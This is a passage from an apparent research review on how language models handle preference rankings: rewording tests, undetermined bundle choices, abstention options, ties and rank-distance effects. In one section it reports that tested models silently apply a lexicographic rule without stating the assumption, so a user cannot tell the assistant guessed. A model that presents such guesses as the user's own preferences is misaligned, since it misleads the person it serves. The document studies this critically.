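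Across six models, answers changed in 21% to 29% of pairs. Changes to the premises as a group, such as reordering or duplicating them, had the least effect (16%). Rewriting individual formulas had a larger effect (25%), and rewriting the conclusion had the largest (34%). In a ranking test, the question most closely corresponds to the conclusion, so testers should reword it as well as the comparisons.

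In the same data, the flip rate rose even as the answers improved. When the prompt told DeepSeek's reasoning model to work step by step, its answers changed in 29.4% of pairs instead of 20.7%. The model became less consistent because the share of pairs it got consistently wrong fell from 29.4% to 13.9%, while the share with both answers right rose from 49.9% to 56.7%.

de Zarzà, de Curtò and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Invariance in Agentic AI*, used paraphrases, longer and shorter versions, and academic or business settings. They also added a "contrastive" version that described alternative scenarios or common misconceptions, which they treat as a control that may alter the meaning. It was the only change that lowered the average score of all seven models. But the study had only 19 problems, and it scored replies by how closely their text resembled a model solution. That measure is useless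 for rankings, because "Ana prefers rice to pasta" and "Ana prefers pasta to rice" contain the same words and would probably score almost alike.

A better control is one where the tester knows the answer must change. Elkins and Chun gave 16 models moral dilemmas in two forms, "they should do it" and "they should not do it". Four small models agreed with 24% of the first kind and, on average, about 23% of the second. They could have ignored the word "not", or tended to reject most statements of either kind. A test that only checked whether answers stayed the same would have passed these models. For Ana, the same check is to swap the foods in a yes-or-no question.

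### When wording carries information

A serious objection to all of these tests is that people choose their words for a reason, and a good reader takes the choice into account. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a study of models that grade texts, gives three reasons why logically equivalent prompts might get different answers. The first is *implicature*, the philosopher Paul Grice's term for what a speaker suggests without saying it. Asking whether a text is "clear and easy to comprehend", instead of just "clear", suggests that ease is in doubt and may raise the standard. The second is that readers use information more readily when the prompt spells it out. The third is that a formal or casual style gives readers information about the speaker and the situation.

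The objection applies to some rewordings of a ranking. "Ana does not prefer pasta to rice" suggests that somebody thought she did, and a reader could take it to mean that she has no preference. "Ana dislikes pasta more than rice" suggests that she dislikes both. The conclusions that Zhou and colleagues rewrote can be odder. One of their examples adds "or five times five equals one" to a statement, which doesn't change whether the statement is true but would make most readers wonder why it was added.

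But an explicit statement overrides an implicature. "Some teenagers criticize Guy" suggests that not all do, yet a speaker can add "in fact, all of them do" without contradiction. A prompt that gives Ana's strict and complete ranking includes such a statement, so saying that pasta ranks below rice may draw attention to pasta but can't reasonably lead anyone to think that she prefers it. The objection is therefore strong when the wording leaves room for a tie, but weak when the wording is just the converse of a stated comparison.

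The new answer also helps show whether a pragmatic reading explains the change. A model that switches from "rice" to "she likes them equally" or "I can't tell" under the negated wording may have read the sentence as a person would, but no sensible reading supports a switch to "pasta".

More reasoning may reduce such effects without showing what caused them. *Entertain, then Cancel* (2026) reports that thinking leads reasoning models to take "some" and "or" more literally. It also reversed a question so that the pragmatic answer became "no", to rule out a habit of saying "yes". If a wording effect on Ana's ranking disappears when a model reasons for longer, the model may have set aside an implicature, or it may have stopped relying on a surface cue.

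## Questions that the ranking does not settle

All the tests so far change a question whose answer follows from Ana's ranking. These changes cannot expose a heuristic that always gives that answer, but a question that the ranking leaves open can expose such a heuristic, because any definite answer must come from something the model added. *Many Solutions, One Answer* (2026) applies a similar idea to puzzles with several valid solutions, and reports that a model's search order affects which solution it gives by default.

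Hosseini and colleagues (2026) put such questions to GPT-5.2, Gemini-2.5-Pro, Claude-4.5-Sonnet and GPT-OSS 120B. The most revealing questions asked the models to compare *bundles*, or sets of items.

### Two foods against two others

Suppose a café sells lunches of two foods, and Ana's assistant has to choose between soup with beans and rice with curry. Her ranking (soup, rice, curry, pasta, beans) only compares single foods, so the assistant needs a principle that extends it to pairs. The usual principle is that a lunch gets better if you replace one of its foods with a food Ana likes more. Economists call preferences that obey this principle *responsive*.

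Aziz, Gaspers and colleagues (2013) give an equivalent check in *Fair Assignment of Indivisible Objects under Ordinal Preferences*. One bundle is at least as good as another if you can match each item in the second with a different item in the first that the person likes at least as much. Soup with rice passes this check against curry with beans, because the person prefers soup to curry and rice to beans. Soup with beans fails against rice with curry, because only soup is as good as rice or curry, and it can be matched with only one of them. Rice with curry also fails against soup with beans, because neither rice nor curry is as good as soup.

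They also prove that a bundle passes exactly when its total value is at least as high as the other bundle's under every set of numerical values that fits the ranking. If Ana's five foods are worth 10, 4, 3, 2 and 1 to her, soup with beans totals 11 and the other pair totals 7. If they are worth 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1, the totals are 6 and 7. Both sets of values fit her ranking, so it doesn't settle the choice. This happens in five of the 15 ways to compare two of her foods with two others.

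A model that answers anyway must use some extra rule. If it uses the *lexicographic rule*, it compares the best item in each bundle and moves on to the next best only if those are the same, so it picks soup with beans. If it adds up the ranks and picks the lower total, it chooses rice with curry, which totals 5, over soup with beans, which totals 6. Both rules favor soup with rice over curry with beans, so only the undetermined pair shows which rule the model uses.

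All of this assumes that foods don't affect each other's value. *Axioms for Top Trading Cycles in Multi-Object Reallocation* (2024) notes that responsive preferences rule out complementarities, where items are worth more together than separately. Rice and curry are an example. The prompt template in the 2026 study doesn't state this assumption, so even its "determined" bundle questions are, strictly speaking, open. A tester should add a sentence to the prompt saying that how much Ana likes one food doesn't depend on what comes with it.

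### What the models chose

The table shows how often each model replied that it couldn't decide on undetermined pairs of bundles, and how often it chose the bundle that the lexicographic rule picks. The lists covered 50 items.

| Model | Complete list: can't decide | Complete list: lexicographic | Shortened list: can't decide | Shortened list: lexicographic | List with ties: can't decide | List with ties: lexicographic |
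|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Claude-4.5-Sonnet | 0.00 | 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.17 | 0.83 | 0.07 | 0.93 | 0.10 | 0.90 |

Claude sometimes reached its remaining answers by adding up the ranks. On pairs where one bundle was better item by item, every model scored 1.00 on every kind of list, except that GPT-OSS scored 0.85 on shortened lists.

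The wording may have discouraged some models from abstaining. Prompts that allowed the reply "Can't decide" reserved it for cases where "there is no preference". Ana may well prefer one lunch without having said which, so a careful reader could think this reply applies only to ties. But the multiple-choice version instead offered an option about insufficient information, and three of the four models still did not choose it on bundles.

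Chance doesn't explain the pattern either. Hosseini and colleagues reran 60 undetermined pairs on Claude and GPT-OSS with the temperature, a setting that controls randomness, at zero. Neither model abstained on any of the pairs, at zero or at the usual temperature.

The models had an extreme preference for the bundle with the best item. In another test, all four models always chose a single highly ranked item over a bundle of several lower-ranked items, even when that bundle held more than 20. A rule that gave the best item a moderate bonus would have favoured the larger bundle once it held enough items.

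### A heuristic that survives rewording

Hosseini and colleagues then asked GPT-5.2 and GPT-OSS about undetermined bundles in three forms. One gave the ranking as a list of codes such as "C9", another put the same codes into sentences, and the third was a story about someone choosing a meal from real dishes. The table shows the share of 60 replies in which the model correctly recognised that the question had no answer. The last row gives accuracy on matched determined pairs.

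| Question | Model | List of codes | Sentences | Story about a meal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undetermined bundles | GPT-5.2 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Undetermined bundles | GPT-OSS 120B | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| Item missing from the ranking | GPT-5.2 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| Item missing from the ranking | GPT-OSS 120B | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.33 |
| Determined bundles | Both | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The models identified undetermined bundles as undetermined in only one of 360 replies. They were adding a rule that the ranking doesn't contain, but an invariance test would have counted this as a success because they behaved the same way in every form and got every determined question right. Stable answers under rewording therefore don't show that a model uses only the preference relation.

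Perfect scores on determined bundles don't show which rule a model uses either. Every lexicographic preference is responsive, so whenever one bundle is better item by item, the lexicographic rule picks it. No determined question of this kind, however it is worded, can distinguish a model that checks the items from one that looks only at the best, but the undetermined pairs can.

The tests don't show how widely a model uses the lexicographic rule. A model might apply it to every pair of bundles, or it might first check whether one bundle is better item by item and use the rule only if neither is. The programs that models wrote when they could run code suggest that they don't check first. Even with code, the models always answered undetermined bundle and ranking questions incorrectly. They wrote their assumption into the program and didn't test whether the question had an answer, though they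 often did check that a solution existed when they wrote code to look for a stable matching.

The code result also rules out carelessness as the main cause. A program that sorts two bundles by rank and compares them from the top never skips or repeats an item in the list. It gives the same answer regardless of the options' order or letters, so a model that relied on it would pass every order and label test.

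### Whether the rule is a sensible default

One reply is that the models' choices were not mistakes. People often leave things unsaid, and an assistant that refuses to choose a lunch for that reason isn't much use. On this view, the lexicographic rule is a reasonable way to choose when the ranking doesn't settle the question.

The lexicographic rule describes a possible set of preferences. If Ana's foods are worth 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1 to her, each is worth more than all the lower-ranked ones combined, so comparing total values gives the same result as the rule. *Competitive Equilibrium with Generic Budgets* (2019) shows that lexicographic preferences are a strict subset of the preferences that come from adding up values, which are a strict subset of responsive preferences. The rule is therefore one of many ways to complete Ana's ranking.

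Whether the lexicographic rule is a good guess depends on facts that the ranking leaves out. Ana would prefer soup with beans if the gap in value between soup and rice is larger than the gap between curry and beans. If you draw her five values uniformly at random between 0 and 1 and assign them in order of rank, this happens only 25% of the time, because curry and beans are two places apart while soup and rice are neighbours. The rule would then be a poor default. If you draw the values from an exponential distribution, in which favourites tend to stand out, it happens 60% of the time, and the rule would be a passable default.

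A default is also easier to defend if the model mentions it. Hosseini and colleagues had counted any definite answer to an undetermined question as wrong, so they rescored the bundle replies and accepted those that stated the lexicographic rule as an assumption. (The strict scores for Gemini and Claude differ slightly from those in the first table.)

| Model | Only "can't decide" counts | Stated assumptions also count |
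|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 0.10 | 0.23 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Claude-4.5-Sonnet | 0.03 | 0.20 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.17 | 0.20 |

The more lenient scoring seems fairer. *AbstentionBench* (2025), a general test of unanswerable questions, also accepts replies that express uncertainty or caveats. But lenient scoring hardly raises the models' scores here, because 70% to 100% of their replies applied the rule without mentioning it. Ana would get soup with beans and could not tell that her assistant had guessed.

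### Missing comparisons and missing items

Separate comparisons can also leave a question open. Suppose a prompt states that Ana prefers soup to rice, soup to pasta, rice to curry and rice to beans. These statements don't determine whether she prefers rice or pasta, but the win-counting heuristic picks rice because it wins two comparisons and pasta wins none.

This *dominance counting* is a reasonable way to guess. Eight complete rankings fit the four comparisons, and rice is above pasta in six of them. The study's comparisons also came from a hidden complete ranking, so an item that beats many others was more likely to be near the top. But this supports only the claim that Ana probably prefers rice. An assistant would need the stronger claim, that she does prefer it, to justify presenting the choice as her own.

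With 100 items and 150 comparisons, Claude named a preferred item for every pair that had no chain, and Gemini did so for half of them. Hosseini and colleagues sorted the reasons that the two models gave for such answers:

| Reason for a definite answer | Gemini-2.5-Pro | Claude-4.5-Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Compared how the two items fared against others | 0.30 | 0.87 |
| Assumed a typing error in the prompt | 0.30 | 0.00 |
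| Recognised that there was no chain but chose anyway | 0.40 | 0.13 |

Some replies that assumed a typing error then invented a chain to connect the two items. In others, a model chose the only one of the two that the comparisons mentioned.

Claude seems to count wins as a fallback, because a model that only counted wins would be unlikely to match Claude's perfect score on chains of nine comparisons. Similarly, in Satla and Nagaraj's results, described earlier, strong preferences for meaningless codes largely disappeared once one option had the highest score. A model's behavior when the ranking gives no answer is therefore weak evidence of its behavior when the ranking does give one.

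A prompt may also give only part of a ranking. If it lists only Ana's top three foods (soup, rice and curry), it doesn't settle whether she prefers pasta or beans. Gemini sometimes completed such lists by adding the missing items in order of their names, which would put beans ahead of pasta. Swapping the names of the two missing items, as in the renaming test, would show whether the answer depended on the names.

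The prompt told the models to rank four items, two of which were missing from the list, and to include only ranked items. Claude, GPT-5.2 and GPT-OSS never followed the instruction to include only ranked items, and Gemini followed it in at most 20% of replies. The models usually returned all four items in order.

The assumption that people prefer the items they list to those they leave out is easier to defend. When models counted how many people preferred one item to another, many of their errors came from including people who had listed only the first. Hosseini and colleagues call this unwarranted, but in the matching part of the same study they follow the standard convention that an unlisted option is unacceptable, which would make it worse than any listed option. A tester should say in the prompt what a missing item means.

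### Adding an option for "not enough information"

The simplest remedy is to tell the model that it may decline to answer. Hosseini and colleagues did this by adding a multiple-choice option for insufficient information when they asked about pairs of items in a set of separate comparisons. The table shows the effect with 150 comparisons. Pairs with a chain needed nine steps. For pairs without a chain, the correct reply was that the prompt doesn't settle the question. The "Net" columns give the sum of the two accuracies minus 1, as in the formula for r. A model that always gave the same kind of reply, definite or not, would score at most 0.

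| Model | Free reply: chain | Free reply: no chain | Net | Multiple choice: chain | Multiple choice: no chain | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Claude-4.5-Sonnet | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.23 | 1.00 | 0.23 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.17 | 0.97 | 0.14 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

With the option, every model scored 1.00 on pairs without a chain, so a test containing only these undetermined questions would have ranked all four models equally. The other pairs show that only Gemini used the option reliably. Claude never called a question open without the option, but with it, Claude also called most of the answerable questions open. GPT-5.2 and GPT-OSS already leaned towards "can't tell" without the option, and adding it made this slightly worse.

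Claude's drop from 1.00 to 0.33 resembles a result on logic questions. In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked three models to classify statements as true or false. Adding "Unknown" as a third option lowered accuracy by 19.8 percentage points on average, although every statement had a definite answer. Replacing "Unknown" with an irrelevant word such as "Cerulean" had nearly the same effect, and one model wrote that it was using the word as a placeholder for uncertainty. The extra option made little difference on ordinary four-option questions.

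Ling and colleagues found that once the option to decline was removed, the models were right about 66% of the time on the questions they had declined. They argue that the models could therefore answer these questions, which overstates the result. Guessing between true and false gives 50%, so on the mixture account the models knew the answer to about a third of the questions and guessed the rest. Abstaining was reasonable on the ones they would have guessed. This doesn't explain why Claude abstained, because it had answered all the pairs with a chain correctly when it could reply freely. The extra option probably changed Claude's threshold for answering, though the multiple-choice format could also have affected its search.

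Warnings in the prompt had mixed results. When GPT-5.2 was told that preferences may not entail an answer and that it should not assume one, it recognised 80% of undetermined bundles instead of none, but its accuracy on determined bundles fell from 1.00 to 0.43. Hosseini and colleagues treat this as replacing one error with another, but part of the fall may have occurred because the model followed the warning. The determined answers depend on the unstated assumption that items don't affect each other's value, and the warning told the model not to make assumptions.

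Worked examples did better for one model, GPT-OSS. After seeing bundle questions that ended in "cannot be determined", it scored 0.97 on determined bundles and 0.83 on undetermined ones. GPT-5.2 scored only 0.10 on the undetermined ones. The bundle examples also did not generalise to other gaps in a ranking. With them in the prompt, GPT-OSS, Claude and Gemini never identified a question about an unranked item as unanswerable. Examples about unranked items raised their scores on those questions to between 0.83 and 0.97.

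A model that gives a definite answer may still have registered the gap in the ranking. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models internally register whether a problem is solvable but often don't say so. In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026) detected unanswerable questions from the internal states of six open-weight models. Their detectors worked across sets of questions that were unanswerable for the same reason, such as missing information in a maths problem. Nobody has tried this with bundles, where it could show whether a model that picks soup with beans has registered that the ranking leaves the choice open.

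Newer models still answer questions that have no correct answer, at least on other tasks. *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026) deleted the correct option from multiple-choice questions. Even when the instructions allowed "none", the eleven models chose a wrong option on 12% to 98% of the questions, depending on the model. Gemini 3.8 Flash made this mistake least often on every benchmark, but its rate ranged from 17% to 54%.

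### Three ways to ask about a tie

Ties give rise to a question whose phrasing matters a great deal. Suppose Ana likes soup best, then rice and curry equally. Is curry one of her top two foods? The ranking doesn't say how to cut the tie. Hosseini and colleagues asked questions like this in three ways:

- **Direct question:** does the item belong to the top k, with "yes", "no" and "uncertain" as possible replies?
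- **List only:** what are the top k items?
- **List, then question:** select the top k items and say whether this one belongs, with only "yes" and "no" as replies.

| Model | Direct question: "uncertain" | List only: included the whole tie | List, then question: "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Claude-4.5-Sonnet | 0.40 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
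| GPT-5.2 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.90 |

Hosseini and colleagues leave open whether the models lacked a stable answer or sensibly adapted to each phrasing. Adapting can be reasonable. A request for a list of two foods is a reason to break the tie, and without an "uncertain" option, "yes" is a fair reply for anyone who counts both tied foods as second.

Gemini's answers are harder to explain that way. When asked only for a list, it always cut the tie to return exactly k items. If it had cut ties the same way when the question named an item, it should sometimes have left that item out, yet it always said that the item belonged. Either naming the item influenced where Gemini cut the tie, or Gemini tended to say "yes". A tester could distinguish these explanations by asking about rice and curry in separate prompts, requiring exactly two foods in each list, and also asking whether each food is outside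 the top two. If the lists include whichever food the question names, the name is acting as a surface cue. If the lists stay the same and the model says "yes" to both versions of the question, the cause is its tendency to say "yes".

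## Varying rank distance and conflict with prior knowledge

Most of the tests so far change only how the prompt presents a fact such as rice ≻ pasta. A tester can also keep the presentation fixed and vary how far apart the two foods are in the ranking, or whether the ranking agrees with what the model already knows about them. The pattern of errors then gives some evidence of how the model reached its answers.

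*Rank distance* is the number of places between two items, so rice and pasta are two places apart in Ana's ranking. Psychologists have long found that people compare distant items faster and more accurately than close ones, a pattern called the *symbolic distance effect*. In a *reverse* distance effect, distant pairs are harder to compare than close ones.

Ana's five foods are too few to measure either effect. The items at the ends of a ranking allow the endpoint shortcut described earlier, so soup and beans have to be left out. That leaves only three pairs, none more than two places apart. A ranking of nine foods leaves seven in the middle, with distances from one to six places.

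### Reading off ranks or stepping through premises

Most people know that a horse is heavier than a cat without thinking about the animals in between. But if they learn strangers' relative heights from a few comparisons, they have to link those comparisons one by one.

Russin and colleagues describe two strategies that reflect this contrast. In the *geometric* strategy, the learner has already stored a rank for each item and compares the two ranks. In the *algebraic* strategy, the learner starts at one item and follows the premises until it meets the other item or reaches the end of the order. If it reaches the end without meeting the other item, that item must lie in the opposite direction.

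Comparing stored ranks and stepping through the premises predict opposite effects of distance. If normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ blurs the stored ranks, a comparison at distance d is correct with probability Φ(d/σ), which rises with d. A learner that steps through the premises guesses if it runs out of steps, so its accuracy is ½ + ½ × P(it finishes). This falls with distance because the learner needs more steps and is less likely to finish.

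The table uses the paper's example settings: σ is 3, the order has nine items, the two end items never appear in a question, and the step limit is a random number from one to five.

| Rank distance | Reading off ranks | Stepping through premises |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 100% |
| 2 | 75% | 85% |
| 3 | 84% | 83% |
| 4 | 91% | 80% |
| 5 | 95% | 78% |
| 6 | 98% | 75% |

More than half of the fall in the last column occurs between distances one and two. Comparing neighbours takes no inference steps, because a premise states the answer. A tester should therefore check that accuracy keeps falling after distance two. If it doesn't, the result may show only that looking up a premise is easier than combining several.

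Russin and colleagues expect learners to use stored ranks for familiar orders and to step through the premises for new ones. Ranking every item in a new order means reading all the premises, which takes more work than following the few that connect two items. But this comparison assumes one question per order. With nine items and an average distance of 3.5, working out all the ranks takes less work than stepping through the premises each time, from the fourth question on. A prompt that asks ten questions about one ranking could therefore bring back the ordinary distance effect.

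### An experiment with alien preferences

In the human experiment, forty participants learned which everyday objects a group of imaginary aliens preferred. They practised with feedback on 100 questions about neighbouring objects in one order of seven, then took two tests without feedback. One test asked about new objects and displayed clues, each showing the aliens' preference between two objects. The other asked about the original seven objects and hid the clues behind grey boxes.

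Each extra place between two objects in the ranking raised the odds of a correct answer by about a third when the objects were familiar, and lowered them by about a third when they were new. Participants took about 5 seconds to compare adjacent new objects and 15 seconds to compare the most distant new pair, but between 1.7 and 3.3 seconds for every familiar pair.

Individual results were less uniform. Only 22 of the 40 participants showed both accuracy trends, compared with about ten expected by chance. Response times were more consistent, and 39 of the 40 participants took longer over new pairs that were further apart.

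### Language models on familiar and new orders

Russin and colleagues then tested 22 open-weight language models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. For the familiar orders, which covered five subjects such as country populations, the prompt contained no comparisons. For the new orders, the prompt listed ten comparisons among eleven first names, such as "Bob > Mike", where ">" meant "is taller than". Every pair appeared in one true statement and one false one, so a model that always answered "true" would score 50%.

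Four models did no better than guessing on the familiar orders. As rank distance increased, 15 of the other 18 became more accurate on the familiar orders and less accurate on the new ones. These results are for direct answers, taken from the probabilities of "true" and "false" before the model wrote anything.

The result for new orders is less clear when all 22 models are included. Fifteen were less accurate at distance six than at distance one. If each model were equally likely to be more or less accurate at distance six, 15 or more would be less accurate about 7% of the time. The comparison is also noisy, because only 20 of the 420 questions in a set were at distance six.

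The results with reasoning are stronger. The researchers cut off each model's reasoning at lengths of up to 1,024 tokens and recorded the shortest length that gave 90% of its best accuracy. For 18 of the 19 models with enough data, this length grew with distance on the new orders and was greater than on the familiar orders.

The written reasoning also contained the expected steps. Comparing items d places apart takes d − 1 inferences, each joining two comparisons that share an item. On the new orders, at every distance, Qwen3-32B and Qwen2.5-32B wrote at least 90% of these inferences within 512 tokens.

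We can't observe such steps when a model answers directly. Falling accuracy in direct answers suggests that the models weren't comparing ranks, but it doesn't show that they followed a chain internally. Russin and colleagues suggest that a model may have too few layers to follow a long chain in a single pass.

The drop that GPT-5.2 and GPT-OSS 120B showed on long chains of stated preferences, in the 2026 Penn State study, looks similar.

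### Stated orders that agree or conflict with prior knowledge

A tester can check whether a model's ranks come from the prompt or from its training by using items with a well-known order and varying the order given in the prompt. A distance test can't distinguish between these two sources. A *congruent* context states the known order, a *reversed* context reverses it, and a *shuffled* context puts the items in a random order. In all three, the correct answer follows the order in the prompt.

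Russin and colleagues predict how a learner would perform if it fell back on known ranks whenever it couldn't finish stepping through the premises. With the settings in the table above, its accuracy at distance six would be 99% in a congruent context and 51% in a reversed one. In a shuffled context, known ranks are right half the time, so falling back on them is no better than guessing.

They first tested this on small transformers, the type of network that most language models use. They trained ten from scratch on many different orders, one of which appeared in 20% of the examples. When the context reversed this frequent order, direct answers about items that weren't neighbours were right less than half the time, so the networks were following the frequent order instead. Writing out steps corrected this, and more distant pairs needed more steps. But when every training example used the same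 order, the networks never learned to override it by reasoning.

The language models showed a weaker version of this result. The instructions told them to use only the comparisons in the prompt, but their direct answers were still more accurate in congruent contexts than in reversed ones in 81 of 110 combinations of model and subject. Accuracy in reversed contexts rose with the length of reasoning in 98 of the 110 combinations. Unlike the small networks, the language models rarely scored far below 50%, so the conflict mostly pushed them towards guessing rather than towards the familiar answer.

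A sample of the reasoning shows how prior knowledge can interfere. In a reversed context about the populations of US states, Qwen2.5-32B joined two chains with a comparison that wasn't in the prompt, "Texas > Kansas". That comparison is true in the real world, but the prompt implied the opposite. In another reply, Qwen3-32B reached the correct conclusion in its reasoning but then gave the wrong answer.

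People showed the same interference when they compared animals' weights "according to the statements". In the shuffled condition, they were right on 95% of questions about neighbours when the statement matched the animals' real weights and 76% when it didn't. For pairs further apart, they were right on 83% to 87% and 56% to 61%, respectively.

In earlier tests with ReCogLab, Liu and colleagues compared congruent and reversed statements with statements about random strings such as "3x0Bn". Models did best on the congruent statements, worse on the random strings, and worst on the reversed statements, which contradicted real sizes. Random strings are probably harder to read than ordinary words, so the comparison may understate how much contradicting real sizes hurts performance.

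### A person with unusual tastes

The same test works for preferences. Suppose most people prefer chocolate to strawberries, strawberries to crackers, crackers to celery, and celery to raw cabbage. The question is whether Ana prefers strawberries or celery.

| Context | Ana's order, given as separate comparisons | Correct answer | Answer from common taste |
|---|---|---|---|
| Congruent | chocolate, strawberries, crackers, celery, cabbage | strawberries | strawberries |
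| Reversed | cabbage, celery, crackers, strawberries, chocolate | celery | strawberries |
| Shuffled | chocolate, celery, cabbage, strawberries, crackers | celery | strawberries |

A full test would use longer rankings, and the correct answers to half of the shuffled questions would match common taste. A model that ignores Ana's ranking and answers from common taste would then get every congruent question right, every reversed question wrong and half of the shuffled questions right.

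The tester also has to measure the model's assumptions about common taste, since people disagree about food more than about the weight of a horse. The tester can ask the model what most people prefer. Asking what Ana prefers without giving a ranking won't work, because the correct reply is that there isn't enough information. Russin and colleagues found that models did worse in reversed contexts when their prior knowledge of the real order was better, so food pairs with an obvious favourite should show the most interference.

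Preferences make a fairer test than facts in one respect. If a prompt says a goldfish is larger than a whale, a model might not use that premise because it is false. But a person can prefer cabbage to chocolate, so a model that answers "chocolate" after being given her ranking has replaced her tastes with other people's. No published study appears to have run this test on a person's stated ranking.

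### Erasing ranks and disabling attention heads

Changing a network's internals can test whether the two strategies use different parts of it. Russin and colleagues looked for a *rank direction*, a direction in the network's internal states along which familiar items line up in order. They removed each item's position along that direction wherever the item appeared. Separately, they disabled the attention heads that drew most on the relevant comparisons while the network reasoned, replacing each head's output with its average output.

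| Network | Change | Familiar order, direct answers | Reversed order, after reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small transformers | Erased the rank direction | Much less accurate | Mostly unaffected |
| Small transformers | Disabled 2 of 32 heads | Unaffected | Much less accurate |
| Qwen3-32B | Erased the rank direction | Less accurate | Unaffected |
| Qwen3-32B | Disabled 32 of 4,096 heads | Little affected | Less accurate |

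Erasing the rank direction also stopped the small networks from favouring the familiar order when they answered reversed questions directly. In Qwen3-32B, erasing a random direction or disabling random heads had little effect.

The evidence is weaker for the language model, Qwen3-32B. Flipping the rank direction made the small networks give the opposite answers about familiar items, with the largest effect on distant pairs. Qwen3-32B's answers didn't reverse. Its direct answers evidently depended on the rank direction, but other information must have contributed too. Two heads also don't always account for stepping. In a different group of small networks, disabling two random heads hurt accuracy on new orders about as much as disabling the selected ones.

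The rank direction in these experiments represented orders learned in training, such as the populations of states, so erasing it can't show whether a model builds a similar set of ranks from a prompt about Ana. But a tester could use the same method to find a direction for how much people generally like each food. If erasing that direction made direct answers about Ana's unusual ranking more accurate, that would show the model's knowledge of common tastes had been interfering with those answers.

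### Why other studies found different distance effects

Earlier work found several distance patterns for orders given in the prompt. Geerts, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Relational reasoning and inductive bias in transformers and large language models*, trained two-layer transformers to compare seven images. When the order stayed fixed during training, the networks learned it from neighbouring pairs and did better on distant pairs. When the order changed each time and appeared only in the prompt, the result depended on how the networks were trained. The table also includes the small networks that Russin and colleagues trained to reason in steps.

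| Training | Distance effect on orders in the prompt |
|---|---|
| Neighbouring pairs only | None: the networks copied stated answers and handled end items, but otherwise guessed |
| Neighbouring and distant pairs | None, though the networks answered unstated pairs correctly |
| Fitting linear relationships | Ordinary |
| Writing out reasoning steps | Reverse |

So an order in the prompt doesn't always produce a reverse effect, and neither does written reasoning. When Russin and colleagues trained networks to write the conclusion reached so far instead of repeating each premise, distant pairs needed slightly fewer steps than close ones.

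Wording may also affect which strategy a language model uses. Geerts and colleagues asked seven models to imagine the items on a number line or on a circle. All but the smallest model did better with the number line, especially when the stated order conflicted with prior knowledge. The number line may have encouraged the models to use ranks, or the circle may have misled them, since a circular order has no top or bottom.

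According to Russin and colleagues, two studies from 2025 reported an ordinary distance effect when language models received the comparisons in the prompt. One is by Wu and Deng. The other, *Position* by Rane, Kirkman and colleagues (2025), borrows principles from research on animal cognition and uses transitive inference as its example. These results need not conflict with the newer one, because models, prompts and the treatment of end items can all change the pattern.

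Accuracy can also hide a distance effect. Singh (2026), in *Emergent Ordinal Geometry in Transformers Trained on Local Comparisons*, trained one-layer transformers on neighbouring pairs from orders of 10 to 20 items. The items' internal representations ended up almost on a line, in the right order. Even when the networks answered every question correctly, the gap between their scores for the right and wrong answers grew with rank distance. Measuring this gap would also be useful for language models that make too few mistakes on rankings for accuracy to vary.

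Singh also found that the end items sat further out than the rest, and attributed this to each having only one neighbour. But in the paper's mathematical argument the end items also have one neighbour each, yet the solution spaces all the items evenly, so the extra distance needs another explanation.

The type of order may matter as well. *Cognitive Effects in Large Language Models* (2023) reports that confidence rose with distance for numbers and animal sizes, but not for months or letters. Singh found that a small Qwen model represented sizes and digits along a line more clearly than months, which makes sense because months repeat in a cycle. That can't explain the result for letters, which don't. A person's preference ranking has a definite top and bottom, but a model has no reason to have learned that ranking in advance.

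### Other causes of a distance effect

An advantage on end items can look like an ordinary distance effect. A model that is always right about pairs that include the first or last of seven items, and guesses on the rest, would score 67% on neighbours, 75% at distance three and 100% at distances five and six, because distant pairs are more likely to include an end item. Some of the language models that Russin and colleagues tested did better on items near the ends, so they used orders of eleven items and asked only about the middle seven. Any test on Ana's preferences needs the same precaution.

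Difficulty in finding items can make either neighbouring or distant pairs harder to compare. In a long printed list, small errors about items' positions mostly affect comparisons between neighbours, which may have happened to GPT-5.2 with 200 items. When the ranking is given as separate comparisons, distant pairs are harder because the model has to find more premises.

Liu and colleagues give evidence of this second problem from a task without ranks. Models read statements about who was friends with whom and counted the links between two people. Most models did well at any distance in networks of ten people, but in larger networks they were reliable only up to about six links. Friendship is mutual and doesn't put people in order, so a failure to use ranks can't explain the loss of accuracy. Adding more people also reduced accuracy much more than adding irrelevant text of the same length,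 so the longer prompt was only part of the difficulty.

A tester can run a similar control for Ana by replacing "prefers" with "sits next to" in her comparisons and asking how many places apart two foods are on a shelf. If accuracy falls at the same distances, the model has trouble following links, and its errors have little to do with preferences.

Long chains may also be difficult because a model wasn't trained on any. *Boule or Baguette?* (2026) trained small transformers on pairs up to a fixed distance apart, then tested them on pairs farther apart. As the task grew, accuracy fell quickly in transformers that answered directly but stayed high in those that wrote out their reasoning.

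An ordinary distance effect does not by itself show that a model is using a surface cue. If the model works out from the prompt that rice is second and pasta is fourth, and compares those ranks, it is using Ana's preferences correctly, even if its ranks are too imprecise to separate some neighbouring items. This method is wrong only when the ranks come from somewhere else, such as common taste.

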